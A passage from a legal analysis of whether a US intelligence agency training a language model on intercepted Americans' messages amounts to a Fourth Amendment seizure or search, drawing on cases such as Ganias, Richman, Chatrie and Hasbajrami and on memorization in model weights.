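The leading case on retention began in November 2003, when Army investigators obtained a warrant for the records of two businesses. Their accountant, Stavros Ganias, stored the records on his office computers. The investigators copied all three of his hard drives, including his personal financial files, and left him the originals. About a year later they had extracted the files the warrant covered, but they kept everything else, as one agent explained, because "you never know what data you may need in the future".

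Investigators later suspected Ganias himself of tax evasion. In April 2006 they obtained a second warrant and searched his personal files in their copy. He had corrected more than 90 entries in the originals two days after the 2003 search, so the old entries survived only in the government's copy. A jury convicted him.

In *United States v. Ganias*, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in New York accepted that investigators often have to copy a whole drive and sort it elsewhere (Chin, 2014). But it held that keeping the unrelated files for two and a half years had deprived Ganias of "exclusive control" over them, which made this a seizure, and that the seizure was unreasonable. The panel reasoned that if the government could keep such files indefinitely in case they became useful, every warrant for particular data would in effect become a general warrant, the kind of unlimited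 authority to take papers that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. It added that even if investigators needed a complete copy to prove that their evidence was authentic, they could not use it for anything else.

The full court reheard *United States v. Ganias* and upheld the conviction because the investigators had relied in good faith on the second warrant (Livingston and Lynch, 2016). It left the constitutional question open, so the panel's holding is not binding, although other judges can still adopt its reasoning.

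The two judges also gave reasons why the government might need to keep a whole drive during an investigation. A single file can be scattered across the drive, extracting it can alter or destroy data, and the defense may need the full copy to check the government's work. They acknowledged, though, that keeping irrelevant personal data raises privacy concerns even if nobody looks at it. Their reasons for keeping the drive do little to justify training on it, since an agency can authenticate evidence without a language model.

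Courts have been less willing to accept the seizure argument when an internet company holds the copy. A federal statute lets investigators order a company to preserve a copy of a user's account while they seek a warrant. In 2019 the government had companies copy the accounts of about one in 820 adults, by Kerr's count. The federal appeals court for the western states held in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022) that such an order was not a seizure. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court analyzed the question in one paragraph. Kerr pointed out on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the defendant's brief had spent only a sentence on it.

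A Nevada magistrate judge gave fuller reasons in *United States v. King* (2023). He noted that the user could still view, change and delete his account, and had never had exclusive control of it because the companies held the data too. Kerr replied in *Nevada Magistrate Judge Recommends Rejecting Internet Preservation Challenge* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that these orders exist to stop users from destroying their data. He added that police who make someone hand over a roommate's package from a shared freezer seize it, even though both roommates had access to the freezer. Kerr seems right about deletion, because a user who can delete only his own copy has lost control of the other one.

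Two federal trial courts also rejected challenges to preservation in May 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Internet Preservation and the Fourth Amendment* explains that in one of the cases, *United States v. Dallmann*, the judge held that Google was not acting as a government agent when it preserved an account. An intelligence agency could not make that argument about messages in its own database.

The retention argument was more successful in a December 2025 ruling. Daniel Richman, a law professor and friend of former FBI director James Comey, had let the FBI copy his computer in 2017 for a limited purpose. Investigators later obtained warrants to search the copy for evidence of leaks, and closed the investigation in 2021 without charging anyone. In September 2025, an FBI agent searched Richman's files again, without a warrant, for a new case against Comey. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the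 federal trial court in Washington held that keeping the files for years after the investigation was "an ongoing unreasonable seizure" (*Richman v. United States*, FindLaw). She wrote that it was unreasonable because the new search showed that the government had no effective safeguards against unlawful access.

Later that month, she added that investigators could not rely on the old warrants to keep any of the data, because they had never separated the files those warrants covered from the rest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Richman v. United States*. She ordered the government to return the files, a remedy that Kerr (2025) called novel in *Searching Old Digital Haystacks*.

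*Richman* is the clearest recent support for treating retention as a continuing seizure, but it is a trial judge's ruling and doesn't bind other courts. The defense lawyer Johnston (2026) wrote in May that courts had not yet decided what limits apply to keeping copies of computers' contents.

### From interception to weights

Under Kerr's test, the agency in the worked example seized the Americans' 200,000 messages when it intercepted them, because it diverted a copy that no official had yet seen. A court that followed *Rosenow* might find no seizure at that point, but it could still treat the interception as a search. Either way, the agency needs a justification for intercepting the messages, and the dispute is whether it needs another one to train on them.

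Kerr's test favors the government on the next step, copying the messages into the training set. The copy gives the agency control of nothing new, and the messages had already left their ordinary course when the agency intercepted them. An American who could not make the agency delete her email before the engineers copied it still cannot afterward.

That changes if the engineers keep the training files after the agency has deleted the messages from its archive. The files would be complete copies, much like the ones in *Ganias*, and keeping them on another computer would make no difference. The agency can avoid the problem by deleting the training files on the same schedule as the archive.

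The model's weights are a harder case. Suppose the agency intercepts an American's email in 2027, fine-tunes a model on it in 2028, deletes the email and the training files in 2032 under a five-year retention limit, and still uses the model in 2034. If the model has memorized the email, the government arguably still possesses it.

In a similar example from Kerr, a user always deletes his emails after ninety days, and on day eighty-nine the government has the provider block the deletion. Kerr would treat the emails as seized on day ninety, because they would have been deleted without the government's intervention. The American in 2034 is in a weaker position because the agency's rules set the deletion date, and she never had the power to delete anything from its archive.

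### The arguments for and against a seizure

The government can argue from *Jacobsen* that there is no seizure without interference with possession. It can add that the interception already ended any exclusive control the American had over her message, so training would take nothing more from her.

The first two premises are strong. The third is weaker because it treats a seizure as a single event. The police may hold a mailed package while they investigate it, but Kerr cites an appeals court ruling that a week was too long when they could have worked faster. The judges in *Ganias* and *Richman* applied a similar idea to digital copies. If they were right, critics of training can argue that the original seizure is still going on and is no longer reasonable, without having to identify a new one.

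That argument has four premises. The first is that keeping a copy continues the seizure. The *Ganias* panel and Kollar-Kotelly support it, but a court that agreed with *Rosenow* or *King* might say that copying was never a seizure. The second is that a continuing seizure must remain reasonable. This is well established for physical property, and it is hard to deny for data if the first premise is true.

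The third premise is that the weights contain the message. The evidence on memorization showed that this is true of some messages but not most. If the model memorized 1 percent of the Americans' messages, the minimum share that Carlini and colleagues estimated for a large public collection, it would contain 2,000 of them. The government would possess no copy of the other 198,000, only a model slightly better at predicting text. Kollar-Kotelly's temporary order in *Richman* covered material "obtained, extracted, or derived" from the files, but her final order covered only material "directly obtained or extracted". A memorized email might fit the narrower wording, but a general improvement in translation would not.

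The fourth premise, that the justification for keeping the message has run out, is hard to carry over from criminal cases to foreign intelligence. The warrant in *Ganias* named two businesses, so investigators could tell which files fell outside it. Section 702 has no comparable list, since the agency may collect everything a foreign target sends or receives. Foreign intelligence work also does not end the way the leak investigation in *Richman* did. The best substitute for such a limit is the deadline the agency's rules set for deleting the message. A court could treat that deadline as evidence of how long retention is reasonable, but breaking a retention rule does not automatically violate the Constitution.

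The critics' argument is therefore strongest against a model that can still reproduce a particular American's message after the agency should have deleted it, which makes the argument depend almost entirely on memorization. The supplier whose signature appears in fifty emails might be able to make it, but an American whom foreigners merely discuss in their own emails could not, however much the model reveals about her, because she never had a right to possess those emails.

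The agency has less control over even a memorized message than it would over a file. Extracting the message often requires the text that came just before it, which the agency may no longer have after 2032. The claim of a continuing seizure is much stronger if an analyst can obtain the message by typing the sender's name, because the agency can then use it much as it could use a stored copy. If no realistic prompt produces the message, a court would probably struggle to find that the government still possesses it in a way that interferes with anyone's rights.

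## Is it a search if only a machine reads the messages?

The Americans in the worked example might do better to argue that the agency searched their messages than that it seized them, because a search requires the government to obtain information but not to interfere with possession. During fine-tuning, software reads all 200,000 of their messages, though perhaps no official reads any of them. The Supreme Court has never decided whether reading by software alone is a search.

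### From *Katz* to *Chatrie*

Until 1967, the Supreme Court looked mainly for a physical trespass when deciding whether the government had conducted a search. That changed with *Katz*, the phone booth case, in which Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurrence supplied the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test that courts still use. In *Katz*, a machine made the recordings and agents listened to them, so the Court did not have to decide whether the recording or the listening was the search.

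In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents aimed a thermal imager at a house to check for heat from marijuana grow lamps. The image showed only warmer and cooler patches. The Court still held that this was a search, and it made no exception for crude data or for data that reveal something only when an agent draws an inference. An agency therefore can't avoid the Fourth Amendment just by having a machine transform private information before an official sees it.

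*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned phone company records that placed a robbery suspect's phone near cell towers, on average 101 times a day. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, even though a company kept them. It reached this conclusion partly because the records covered everyone, so investigators could reconstruct the past of a person they'd had no interest in at the time. This reason applies equally well to an archive of messages.

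The latest case is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police had no suspect, so they got a "geofence" warrant. It required Google to report which phones had been within 150 meters of the building in the hour around the robbery. More than 500 million people had turned on Google's Location History service, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users, then a two-hour record for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

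Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson, held that even two hours of this data was enough for a search. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there was a search but rejected the *Katz* test. He would have treated the data as Chatrie's own property, one of his "effects". Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented, Thomas only because he thought the Court should not have decided the question. Kerr called the majority opinion surprising and expansive in *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*.

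For training, the timing of the search matters more than its length. Kagan wrote that the police conducted a search when they "gained access to" the data, and elsewhere that they "acquired" or "demand" it. These verbs describe officers getting information from Google, not Google's computers going through the records. But *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), from NACDL, the association of criminal defense lawyers whose staff litigated the case, points out that the warrant made Google search the histories of hundreds of millions of users to find the 19. The majority did not say whether that filtering was a search of everyone else. Gorsuch came closest, counting one search when the government compelled Google to "rummage through Mr. Chatrie's data" and another when officers examined the results, but he too was writing only about Chatrie.

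Kerr suggested in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2026) that Chatrie's case might settle how much of a database the government searches when it runs a filter through it, a question on which lower courts disagree. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that geofence warrants are general warrants, because Google had to go through 592 million accounts to answer one. Chatrie made a similar argument about the first step of his warrant. The Supreme Court left that argument to the court below, along with the question of whether the warrant was specific enough and rested on probable cause.

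Two other passages in *Chatrie* help the Americans in the example. The majority listed emails among the things that a user reasonably regards as his own even when they are stored on a company's servers, so the Americans start with a strong expectation of privacy, even if the interception later weakened it. Alito also objected that the police never saw Google's files, only a spreadsheet that Google had generated from them, but the majority still found a search. By that reasoning, a model's summary of an email can expose it just as a verbatim copy would.

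### The human-exposure theory

Under the human-exposure theory, the government does not conduct a search until information reaches a person. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), Kerr, the theory's best-known defender, measures a search mainly by the filter setting, meaning what the computer was looking for. He asks what a human observer learns from the results, expressly or by implication, and gives no weight to how much raw data passed through the filter.

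Suppose an analyst asks a computer which of the 200,000 messages mention a certain shipyard, and it finds three. She learns what those three say. She also learns that the other 199,997 don't mention the shipyard, which is a trivial fact about the people who wrote them. If she had asked which Americans wrote to an abortion clinic, the list would tell her something sensitive about everyone on it and, by implication, something about everyone else. The computer would read the same messages in either case, so a test based on the amount of data read would treat the two questions alike.

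The theory has good support in *United States v. Karo* (1984). Drug agents had hidden a radio beeper in a can of ether and let a suspect take it away. The Court held that handing over the can was not a search because an unmonitored beeper conveys no information, and it said it had never treated a merely potential invasion of privacy as a search. It held that the agents did conduct a search when they used the beeper to check whether the can was inside a house.

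Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied the same idea to intelligence work in December 2005, days after the press revealed the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance. He argued in the Washington Post that machines cannot invade privacy by themselves, and that initial sifting by computers keeps officers from reading most messages. The law professor Matthew Tokson gave a fuller account in 2011, arguing that a loss of privacy requires "an observer capable of judging us and imposing social sanctions". *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, quotes this passage.

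Tokson was trying to protect privacy, though. Courts had held that people give up their privacy in information they hand to a company, even if only the company's machines handle it, and he replied that exposing information to a machine cannot take anyone's privacy away. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), however, the Supreme Court had treated a phone company's automatic switching equipment just like a human operator. This is a problem for the government, because if a caller reveals a number to a company by dialing it into a machine, it is hard to see why a message read by an agency's machine has not been read by the agency. The government's best answer is that *Smith* was based on the risk the caller took that the company would pass the number on, which existed whether or not anyone at the company looked at it.

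The Texas note modifies the human-exposure theory to cover harm that occurs without human review. In 2023 the FISC, which regards automated processing as less intrusive than human review, nevertheless worried about an algorithm adding an American to a no-fly list without any official having read her messages. Under a strict human-exposure theory, no search has occurred, even though she can't board her plane. The note's test is therefore whether information has become observable, meaning that someone can perceive it or interact with it. Information that stays inside an automated system doesn't meet this test, but a no-fly entry does because it changes what happens at the airport. Meeting the test brings closer legal scrutiny but doesn't by itself make the action unreasonable.

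The note also extends the theory to AI. It reports that Kerr exempts AI queries from his analysis because nobody can see how such a system reaches its results, which presumably means that nobody can state the filter setting. The note proposes ignoring the system's internal workings and examining what it produces. This is sensible for outputs, since a court can read what an analyst saw on her screen even if no one can interpret the model's weights.

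### Dogs, chemical tests and hash matches

Courts have long held that some tests that reveal a single fact are not searches. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court said that having a trained dog sniff a traveler's luggage was not a search, because the sniff discloses only whether drugs are present and nobody opens the bag. A year later, in *Jacobsen*, it said the same of a chemical test on white powder from a damaged package, which could show only whether the powder was cocaine. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the rule to a dog that an officer walked around a car during a traffic stop. Nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing illegal drugs, so a test that detects only those drugs does not invade any legally protected privacy.

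Security Boulevard's *Geofence Warrants and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects the comparison between AI and drug-sniffing dogs, partly because AI gives probabilities and makes mistakes where a dog gives a certain answer. This reason is weak because dogs also make mistakes. Justice David Souter's dissent in *Caballes* cited tests in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5 and 60 percent of the time, but the majority was unmoved because a false alert doesn't in itself reveal anything private. The essay's better reason is that an AI system "interprets context, infers intent, and constructs narratives from data", so it reports much more than the presence of contraband. The *Caballes* majority distinguished *Kyllo* on this ground, since a thermal imager could detect lawful activity inside a home and a drug dog could not. A language model trained on private messages is more like the imager,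 because it can also reveal lawful activity.

Hash matching is closer to machine reading. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and two different files are extremely unlikely to share one. Email companies compare the hashes of users' attachments with those of known images of child sexual abuse, and report matches to a national clearinghouse, which informs the police. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company's own scanning. Under *Jacobsen*, the government may also repeat what a private party has done, so defendants argue that an officer who opened a matched file went further than the company's software.

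In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software flagged one of four images attached to an email as a match for known child pornography. An analyst at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children then opened the email and all four images. Then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Tenth Circuit, held that this was a search by the government. Nobody at AOL had opened the email, and the other three images could have shown anything. He left open whether it would have been a search if the analyst had opened only the matched image.

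Four other appeals courts have since divided evenly on that question. *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020) allowed police to open matched files without a warrant. The judges thought a match made the contents almost certain, so an officer who opened the file only confirmed them, much as the chemical test had confirmed the cocaine. *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and *United States v. Maher* (2024) required a warrant. No Google employee had looked at the defendants' files, and the officers who opened them learned what the images showed.

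None of these cases decides whether a government computer conducts a search by scanning messages, because private companies did the scanning. But a court that follows either side would have trouble giving an intelligence agency everything it wants. If a machine's reading counts for less than a person's, as in *Wilson* and *Maher*, the agency can more easily defend training, but the machine's scan does not help justify an analyst's later reading of a flagged message. If a machine's result can substitute for a person's viewing, as in *Reddick* and *Miller*, the agency would have more trouble claiming that it learned nothing when its own software produced such a result.

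### Objections and replies

Posner was defending computers that looked for names, addresses and phone numbers, but software can now interpret what it reads. A model could go through ten thousand messages and tell an analyst in one sentence that a couple is separating. Defenders of the human-exposure theory can reply that this sentence invades the couple's privacy, and that under the theory a search occurs when the analyst reads it. They are right, and the spreadsheet in *Chatrie* supports them, but it can be hard to find out what the analyst was exposed to. After a keyword search, a log can show which messages appeared on her screen. The sentence about the couple might draw on forty emails, and if the model answered from its weights, there would be no record of which ones.

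Automated results can also harm people whom no official has read about. The no-fly list is the standard example, and observability deals with it fairly well, but it deals less well with mistakes. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a critical review of Kerr's book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, opens with the case of Randal Reid. Police arrested him in Georgia for purse thefts in Louisiana, where he had never been, after facial recognition software wrongly identified him as the thief. A false match reveals nothing true about a person, so a theory about the exposure of private information doesn't explain what was wrong with it. The theory's defenders can fairly answer that it doesn't have to, because an arrest is a seizure of the person, which needs probable cause whatever the software did, and someone on a no-fly list can claim a denial of due process.

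The general-warrant objection is harder to answer. In 1763 British ministers, angered by a newspaper's attack on the king's speech, issued a warrant for its authors, printers and publishers without naming any of them. Officers arrested 49 people and took the papers of John Wilkes, a member of Parliament. Americans followed the affair closely, and the Fourth Amendment requires warrants to contain particular descriptions partly because of warrants like this one. To critics, a government that has machines read everyone's messages is doing the same thing with less effort. Ferguson (2024) wants courts to emphasize the old principle against rummaging in digital surveillance cases. Cato Institute (2016), writing about aerial surveillance of Baltimore, called recording everything so that officials can find things later "pre-search", and argued that the amendment should apply even though the order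 of events is reversed. Fine-tuning fits that description, since it prepares the whole archive for questions that nobody has yet asked.

*Chatrie* gives this objection some new support. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. The majority replied that the danger lay in the government's power to reach all of a person's movements, a "virtual panopticon", however few hours it chose to look at. If the power itself is the danger, then creating such a power deserves attention before anyone uses it. But the Court used this reasoning to explain why a small disclosure was a search. It did not hold that a search can occur without any disclosure, and *Karo* still weighs against that view.

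Kerr replies that if courts measured a search by everything that passed through the filter, the government could hardly ever search a large database, because a limitless search is unconstitutional even with a warrant. The judges in *United States v. Smith* accepted that result for geofences, but few courts are likely to accept it for every database.

*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues instead that a scan avoids many of the usual problems of mass surveillance if it reports private details only when it is highly confident and withholds whatever is unlikely to be relevant. The article opens with a device that Justice William Brennan imagined in his *Jacobsen* dissent, which could detect cocaine inside a building from the street. Brennan objected to the Court's rule partly because he feared that police would drive through neighborhoods scanning every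 home. That prospect is less troubling if the device detects only cocaine. A general language model meets neither of the article's conditions. It has no confidence threshold for reporting details, and it doesn't withhold irrelevant ones unless someone builds a separate filter.

### Does adjusting weights obtain information?

Training transfers information in a technical sense. A model that has memorized a phone number holds about 32 bits that it did not hold before. The legal question is whether the government has obtained something. Under the human-exposure theory it has not, because the training program does not show the text to anyone. The model resembles the beeper in *Karo* before anyone monitored it. An important difference is that the beeper had not yet gathered any information, whereas the weights may already contain part of an email.

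Intercepted messages that only a machine has read are like a tape from a hidden recorder that nobody has played. Many people would say the eavesdropping happened when the recorder ran, and *Katz* treated listening and recording together. In the worked example, however, the recording corresponds to the interception, which came before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adds another way to retrieve parts of the messages, so it seems most natural to say that any new search happens when someone retrieves them.

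Observability is hard to apply here because every message in the training data shifts the weights slightly, so a faint trace of each American's emails leaves the system whenever the model translates a sentence. If any trace is enough for a search, the agency searches all 200,000 messages as soon as someone uses the model. If it isn't, courts need a threshold, and the Texas note doesn't supply one. Differential privacy could, because with a small enough epsilon, an observer can hardly tell from the model whether a given message was in the training data, and it would be strange to say that the model had exposed it.

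The agency also has to keep people from reading the messages. Engineers commonly read samples of their training data to catch errors, and they test a model by reading what it produces. If an engineer opens an American's email to check its formatting, a human has observed it, and the agency can no longer use the theory for that email. It would have to rely on its authority for the original interception.

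The answer also depends on what the agency is building. A translation model is the easiest case for the government, because the agency wants to learn how people use words, not what any one of them said. Even Gorsuch's approach might not help the Americans, because he defined a search as looking through something "for the purpose of finding something", and the agency isn't trying to find anything in their emails. The general-warrant objection is weak too, unless the model also reproduces memorized signatures and addresses.

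A threat classifier, which labels each message as dangerous or harmless, does look for something. People may also read messages while the agency builds it. To train a classifier in the usual way, someone must first label examples, and an analyst who labels an American's email has read it. Then comes the scan itself. Suppose that 20 of the Americans' 200,000 messages concern a real threat, and that the classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

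real threats flagged = 0.90 × 20 = 18

harmless messages flagged = 0.01 × 199,980 ≈ 2,000

share of flagged messages that are real threats = 18 / 2,018 ≈ 0.9 percent

Analysts who follow up every alert will read about 2,000 harmless messages to find 18 that matter. Under the human-exposure theory, each of those readings is a possible search, but the scan of the roughly 198,000 messages that the classifier did not flag doesn't count. The scan could be a search of all 200,000 under Gorsuch's definition, since the agency is looking through each one for a threat. The reasoning in the dog-sniff cases doesn't exempt the scan, because a threatening message isn't contraband. An alert that is wrong 99 times in 100 also leads a person to read private correspondence, whereas a dog's false alert does not by itself show anyone what is in the bag.

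A general language model falls between the two. During training it looks for nothing in particular, so Kerr's test has no filter setting to measure and Gorsuch's definition fits badly. Once trained, it can answer almost any question about lawful private life. The thermal imager in *Kyllo* could also reveal lawful private activity, which distinguished it from a drug-sniffing dog. A court that followed current doctrine would probably find no search in the training and consider a claim only once the model gave an answer that revealed something from an American's messages. Even then, the American could challenge only the use of her own messages. If the model described her from foreigners' emails, it would have exposed their correspondence, in which she has no expectation of privacy.

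## Does lawful collection cover every later use?

The agency in the worked example can argue that training is not a search because it already holds the 200,000 messages lawfully. Whether that argument succeeds depends on which of two rules a court applies. Under a single-event rule, the Fourth Amendment imposes no further limits after a lawful acquisition, so the government may examine what it holds as often as it likes and for any reason. Under a separate-event rule, lawfully holding something does not by itself entitle officials to examine it, and they need a new justification for any intrusion beyond what their original reason allowed. Courts have applied the separate-event rule to films, phones and bloodstained clothes, and the single-event rule to DNA databases, but they disagree about which rule applies to intercepts.

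### Films, phones and clothes

In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a carrier delivered twelve packages of film to the wrong company. Employees opened them and saw from the drawings and descriptions on the boxes that the films were probably pornographic. One employee held a film up to the light but couldn't see what was on it. FBI agents collected the packages and watched the films on a projector without a warrant. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that authority to possess a package does not include authority to examine its contents. He reasoned that the agents could only guess from the labels what the films showed, so projecting them was a further search. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but a majority later built on it in *Jacobsen*.

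In *Riley v. California* (2014), San Diego police took a phone from David Riley's pocket when they arrested him. A detective looked through it and found photographs and videos that helped tie him to a gang shooting. Police don't need a warrant to search a person they arrest, since they may have to protect themselves and stop him from destroying evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this rule let them take the phone but not look through its data, because a phone in police custody endangers nobody and holds far more about a person's life than anything else he is likely to carry.

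The third case is *United States v. Davis* (2012), from the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states. Earl Davis went to a hospital in 2000 with a gunshot wound and said that someone had robbed him. Police took his clothes as evidence of the shooting. Officers from another county, who suspected him of a murder, later had a DNA profile made from the blood on the clothes. The profile did not match DNA from that murder, but it stayed in the local database, where it later matched DNA from a different killing. The court held that the police had lawfully taken the clothes but had conducted a separate, unreasonable search when they extracted the profile without a warrant. It upheld Davis's conviction for the second killing because the police had acted in good faith.

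In each of these cases, the officials' reason for holding the object did not extend to examining its contents. An intelligence agency has a stronger argument because it intercepts a foreigner's messages to read them. It can claim that its original authority already covers examining the contents, and none of the three precedents addresses that claim.

### DNA databases

Lamar Johnson, who was on probation for robbery, had to give a blood sample for the FBI's national DNA database. He argued that every comparison of his profile with a crime-scene sample would be a new search. In *Johnson v. Quander* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. It compared the database to a collection of fingerprints and worried about the burden on police if people could challenge every comparison. In *Boroian v. Mueller* (2010), the appeals court in Boston extended this ruling to a man who had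 finished his probation and wanted his profile deleted. It held that the government could keep a lawfully made profile and continue matching it, because the matching was not a separate search.

These decisions are compatible with *Davis*. Making a profile from someone's blood is a search, but matching a lawful profile again only reuses what the government has already extracted. The Boston court's ruling was also narrow. Boroian had not alleged that anyone was analyzing his stored blood for further information, and the court did not approve such analysis in advance.

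An email that an analyst has already read resembles the stored profile, and the DNA cases suggest that the agency can consult it again. An unopened email is more like the stored blood, since the government has it but has not yet learned what it contains. Most of the messages in a large archive may be unopened.

### Incidental collection

Courts have largely agreed that the agency may collect Americans' messages. In 2010, Mohamed Mohamud, a U.S. citizen, tried to set off a bomb at a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon, not knowing it was a fake supplied by the FBI. The government had obtained some of his emails by monitoring a foreigner abroad. In *United States v. Mohamud* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the government needed no warrant to collect those emails because its target was a foreigner outside the country. As *Automated Databases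 and Hand-Typed Queries* recounts, the court added that Mohamud had a weaker expectation of privacy in what he had already shared with his correspondent.

In *United States v. Muhtorov* (2021), the Tenth Circuit reached the same result for a permanent resident in Colorado whom a jury had convicted of supporting an Uzbek terrorist group. The court relied partly on the plain-view doctrine, under which police who are lawfully in a place may seize incriminating things they can see there. An agency that lawfully reads a foreigner's mail necessarily sees the other person's side of the correspondence. The court also counted the FISC-approved privacy procedures in the government's favor.

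Neither appeals court decided whether an agency may later search the stored messages for an American. Anyone who objects to training on the 200,000 messages therefore has to accept, for now, that the agency collected them lawfully, and must rely on the separate-event rule.

### *United States v. Hasbajrami*

The main authority for applying that rule to intercepts is *United States v. Hasbajrami*. On September 6, 2011, federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident, at Kennedy Airport in New York as he was about to board a flight to Turkey. He had been emailing a foreigner who told him how to reach Pakistan and join a terrorist group. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists, and the judge sentenced him to fifteen years in prison.

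Before pleading guilty, Hasbajrami asked his lawyer whether warrantless wiretaps played any part in the case, and the lawyer said no. In February 2014, when Hasbajrami was already in prison, the government disclosed that some of its evidence derived from Section 702. Judge John Gleeson let him withdraw the plea but refused to suppress the evidence. Gleeson agreed with the government that it would be "perverse" to let officials review everything they had lawfully collected but restrict their targeted review of the same material. Hasbajrami pleaded guilty again and kept his right to appeal.

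In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the incidental collection. At oral argument, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had queried its databases for Hasbajrami. Judge Gerard Lynch concluded that such a query should count as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" and must itself be reasonable.

Lynch did not object to the agency keeping the messages, since it keeps them to follow the foreigner. He also accepted that an FBI agent can look through a box in the evidence locker again without a new warrant. But *Riley* and similar cases showed that lawful collection does not always justify a later search, and the scale of Section 702 makes the locker a poor comparison. By 2011 the program was collecting about 250 million internet communications a year, probably too many for analysts to review as they arrived. Lynch wrote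 that if agents could search all of them just in case they contained something about a suspect, the program would begin to look like a dragnet and a query "more like a general warrant".

Lynch was also concerned that a query could assemble so many of an American's messages, collected from many foreign targets, that together they would resemble what the NSA would have gathered by targeting her, which the statute forbids. He thought it could also matter who was searching. The FBI searching its own files is close to ordinary police work, but the FBI asking the NSA to search its far larger archive is not. Lynch did not decide whether queries need a warrant, and sent the case back for the trial court to find out what the government had done.

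In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (DeArcy Hall, 2025), Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall decided the question that Lynch had avoided. She ruled on December 2, 2024, and a redacted version of the opinion became public the next month. She reasoned that if a query is a separate event, it presumptively requires a warrant, as any other search does. Otherwise the government could store Americans' messages and search them "on demand without limitation". Most details of the queries are redacted, but the ACLU (2026), which supports Hasbajrami on appeal, says that FBI agents ran dozens of them in 2011.

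The government relied on the foreign intelligence exception, which lets it conduct some surveillance without a warrant. DeArcy Hall applied a two-part test, which requires that the purpose go beyond ordinary law enforcement and that a warrant requirement be likely to hinder the government in getting time-sensitive information. She accepted that the government met the first part but found that it failed the second. She noted that a live message can be lost before anyone intercepts it, but these messages were already stored, and the agents had run their queries over many months. She also held that the queries would have been unreasonable even if the exception had applied.

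She nevertheless refused to suppress the evidence. Courts exclude evidence mainly to deter misconduct, and the agents had followed procedures approved by the FISC and had no reason then to think they needed a warrant. She also limited her ruling to this case, partly because Congress had changed the law on queries since 2011.

The trial judge's reasoning is weakest on the DNA cases. The government cited *Johnson v. Quander*, and she dismissed it in a footnote because the Second Circuit had already called querying a separate event. That was proper because the Second Circuit's rulings bind her, but it doesn't explain why searching a message database differs from searching a DNA database. The reasoning about stored blood explains the difference better, because a query can expose emails that nobody in the government has ever read.

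The Second Circuit heard the new appeal on April 28, 2026, and had not published a decision by early December. If it affirms, the FISC would still not require a warrant for queries, but federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could exclude evidence that agents obtained without one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026).

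### The FISC's view of the whole program

The FISC asks whether the Section 702 program as a whole, including its queries, is reasonable, rather than treating each query as a separate constitutional event. It restated this position on April 4, 2024, when Judge Anthony Trenga approved that year's procedures. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications* summarizes the decision.

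*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains the FISC's reasoning. Three sets of procedures each limit the intrusion: analysts choose foreign targets for an intelligence reason, minimization removes or masks irrelevant information about Americans, and every query needs a proper purpose. The FISC weighed the remaining intrusion against the government's interest in national security and found the program reasonable without assessing each query separately.

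The Texas note prefers this approach to the Second Circuit's. It argues that a phone can hold nearly everything about its owner's life, whereas an American's emails to foreign intelligence targets show only a narrow part of the sender's. This is a fair criticism of the analogy to *Riley*, at least for someone who wrote to one target twice, but it is less convincing for an American with family or business abroad who has corresponded with several targets for years.

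There is also a practical case for the FISC's view. According to Lawfare, the court's 11 part-time judges issued only 352 individual surveillance orders in 2023 and could not handle a warrant application for every query about an American. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says agencies often run such queries as a first step, before they could have probable cause.

The strength of the whole-program argument depends on how well its safeguards work. The Just Security essay notes that the FBI has run millions of queries about Americans, and that the FISC called the FBI's violations of the rules "persistent and widespread". Agents had looked up political donors and people arrested at protests. Compliance has since improved. Brookings cites a March 2025 FISC opinion and an October 2025 report by the Justice Department's inspector general, which both credit reforms that Congress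 passed in 2024. Minimization may be the weaker safeguard. DeArcy Hall quotes a federal privacy board's 2014 finding that the NSA's rules required it to destroy irrelevant messages about Americans but that "this destruction rarely happens".

### Does the separate-event reasoning reach training?

A query for the American supplier in the worked example returns her fifty emails to an analyst. The fine-tuning run is broader than a query because it uses all 200,000 emails, but it is less directed at anyone because it doesn't target anyone by name or return any emails. The reasoning in *Hasbajrami* therefore supports arguments both for and against treating the run as a separate search.

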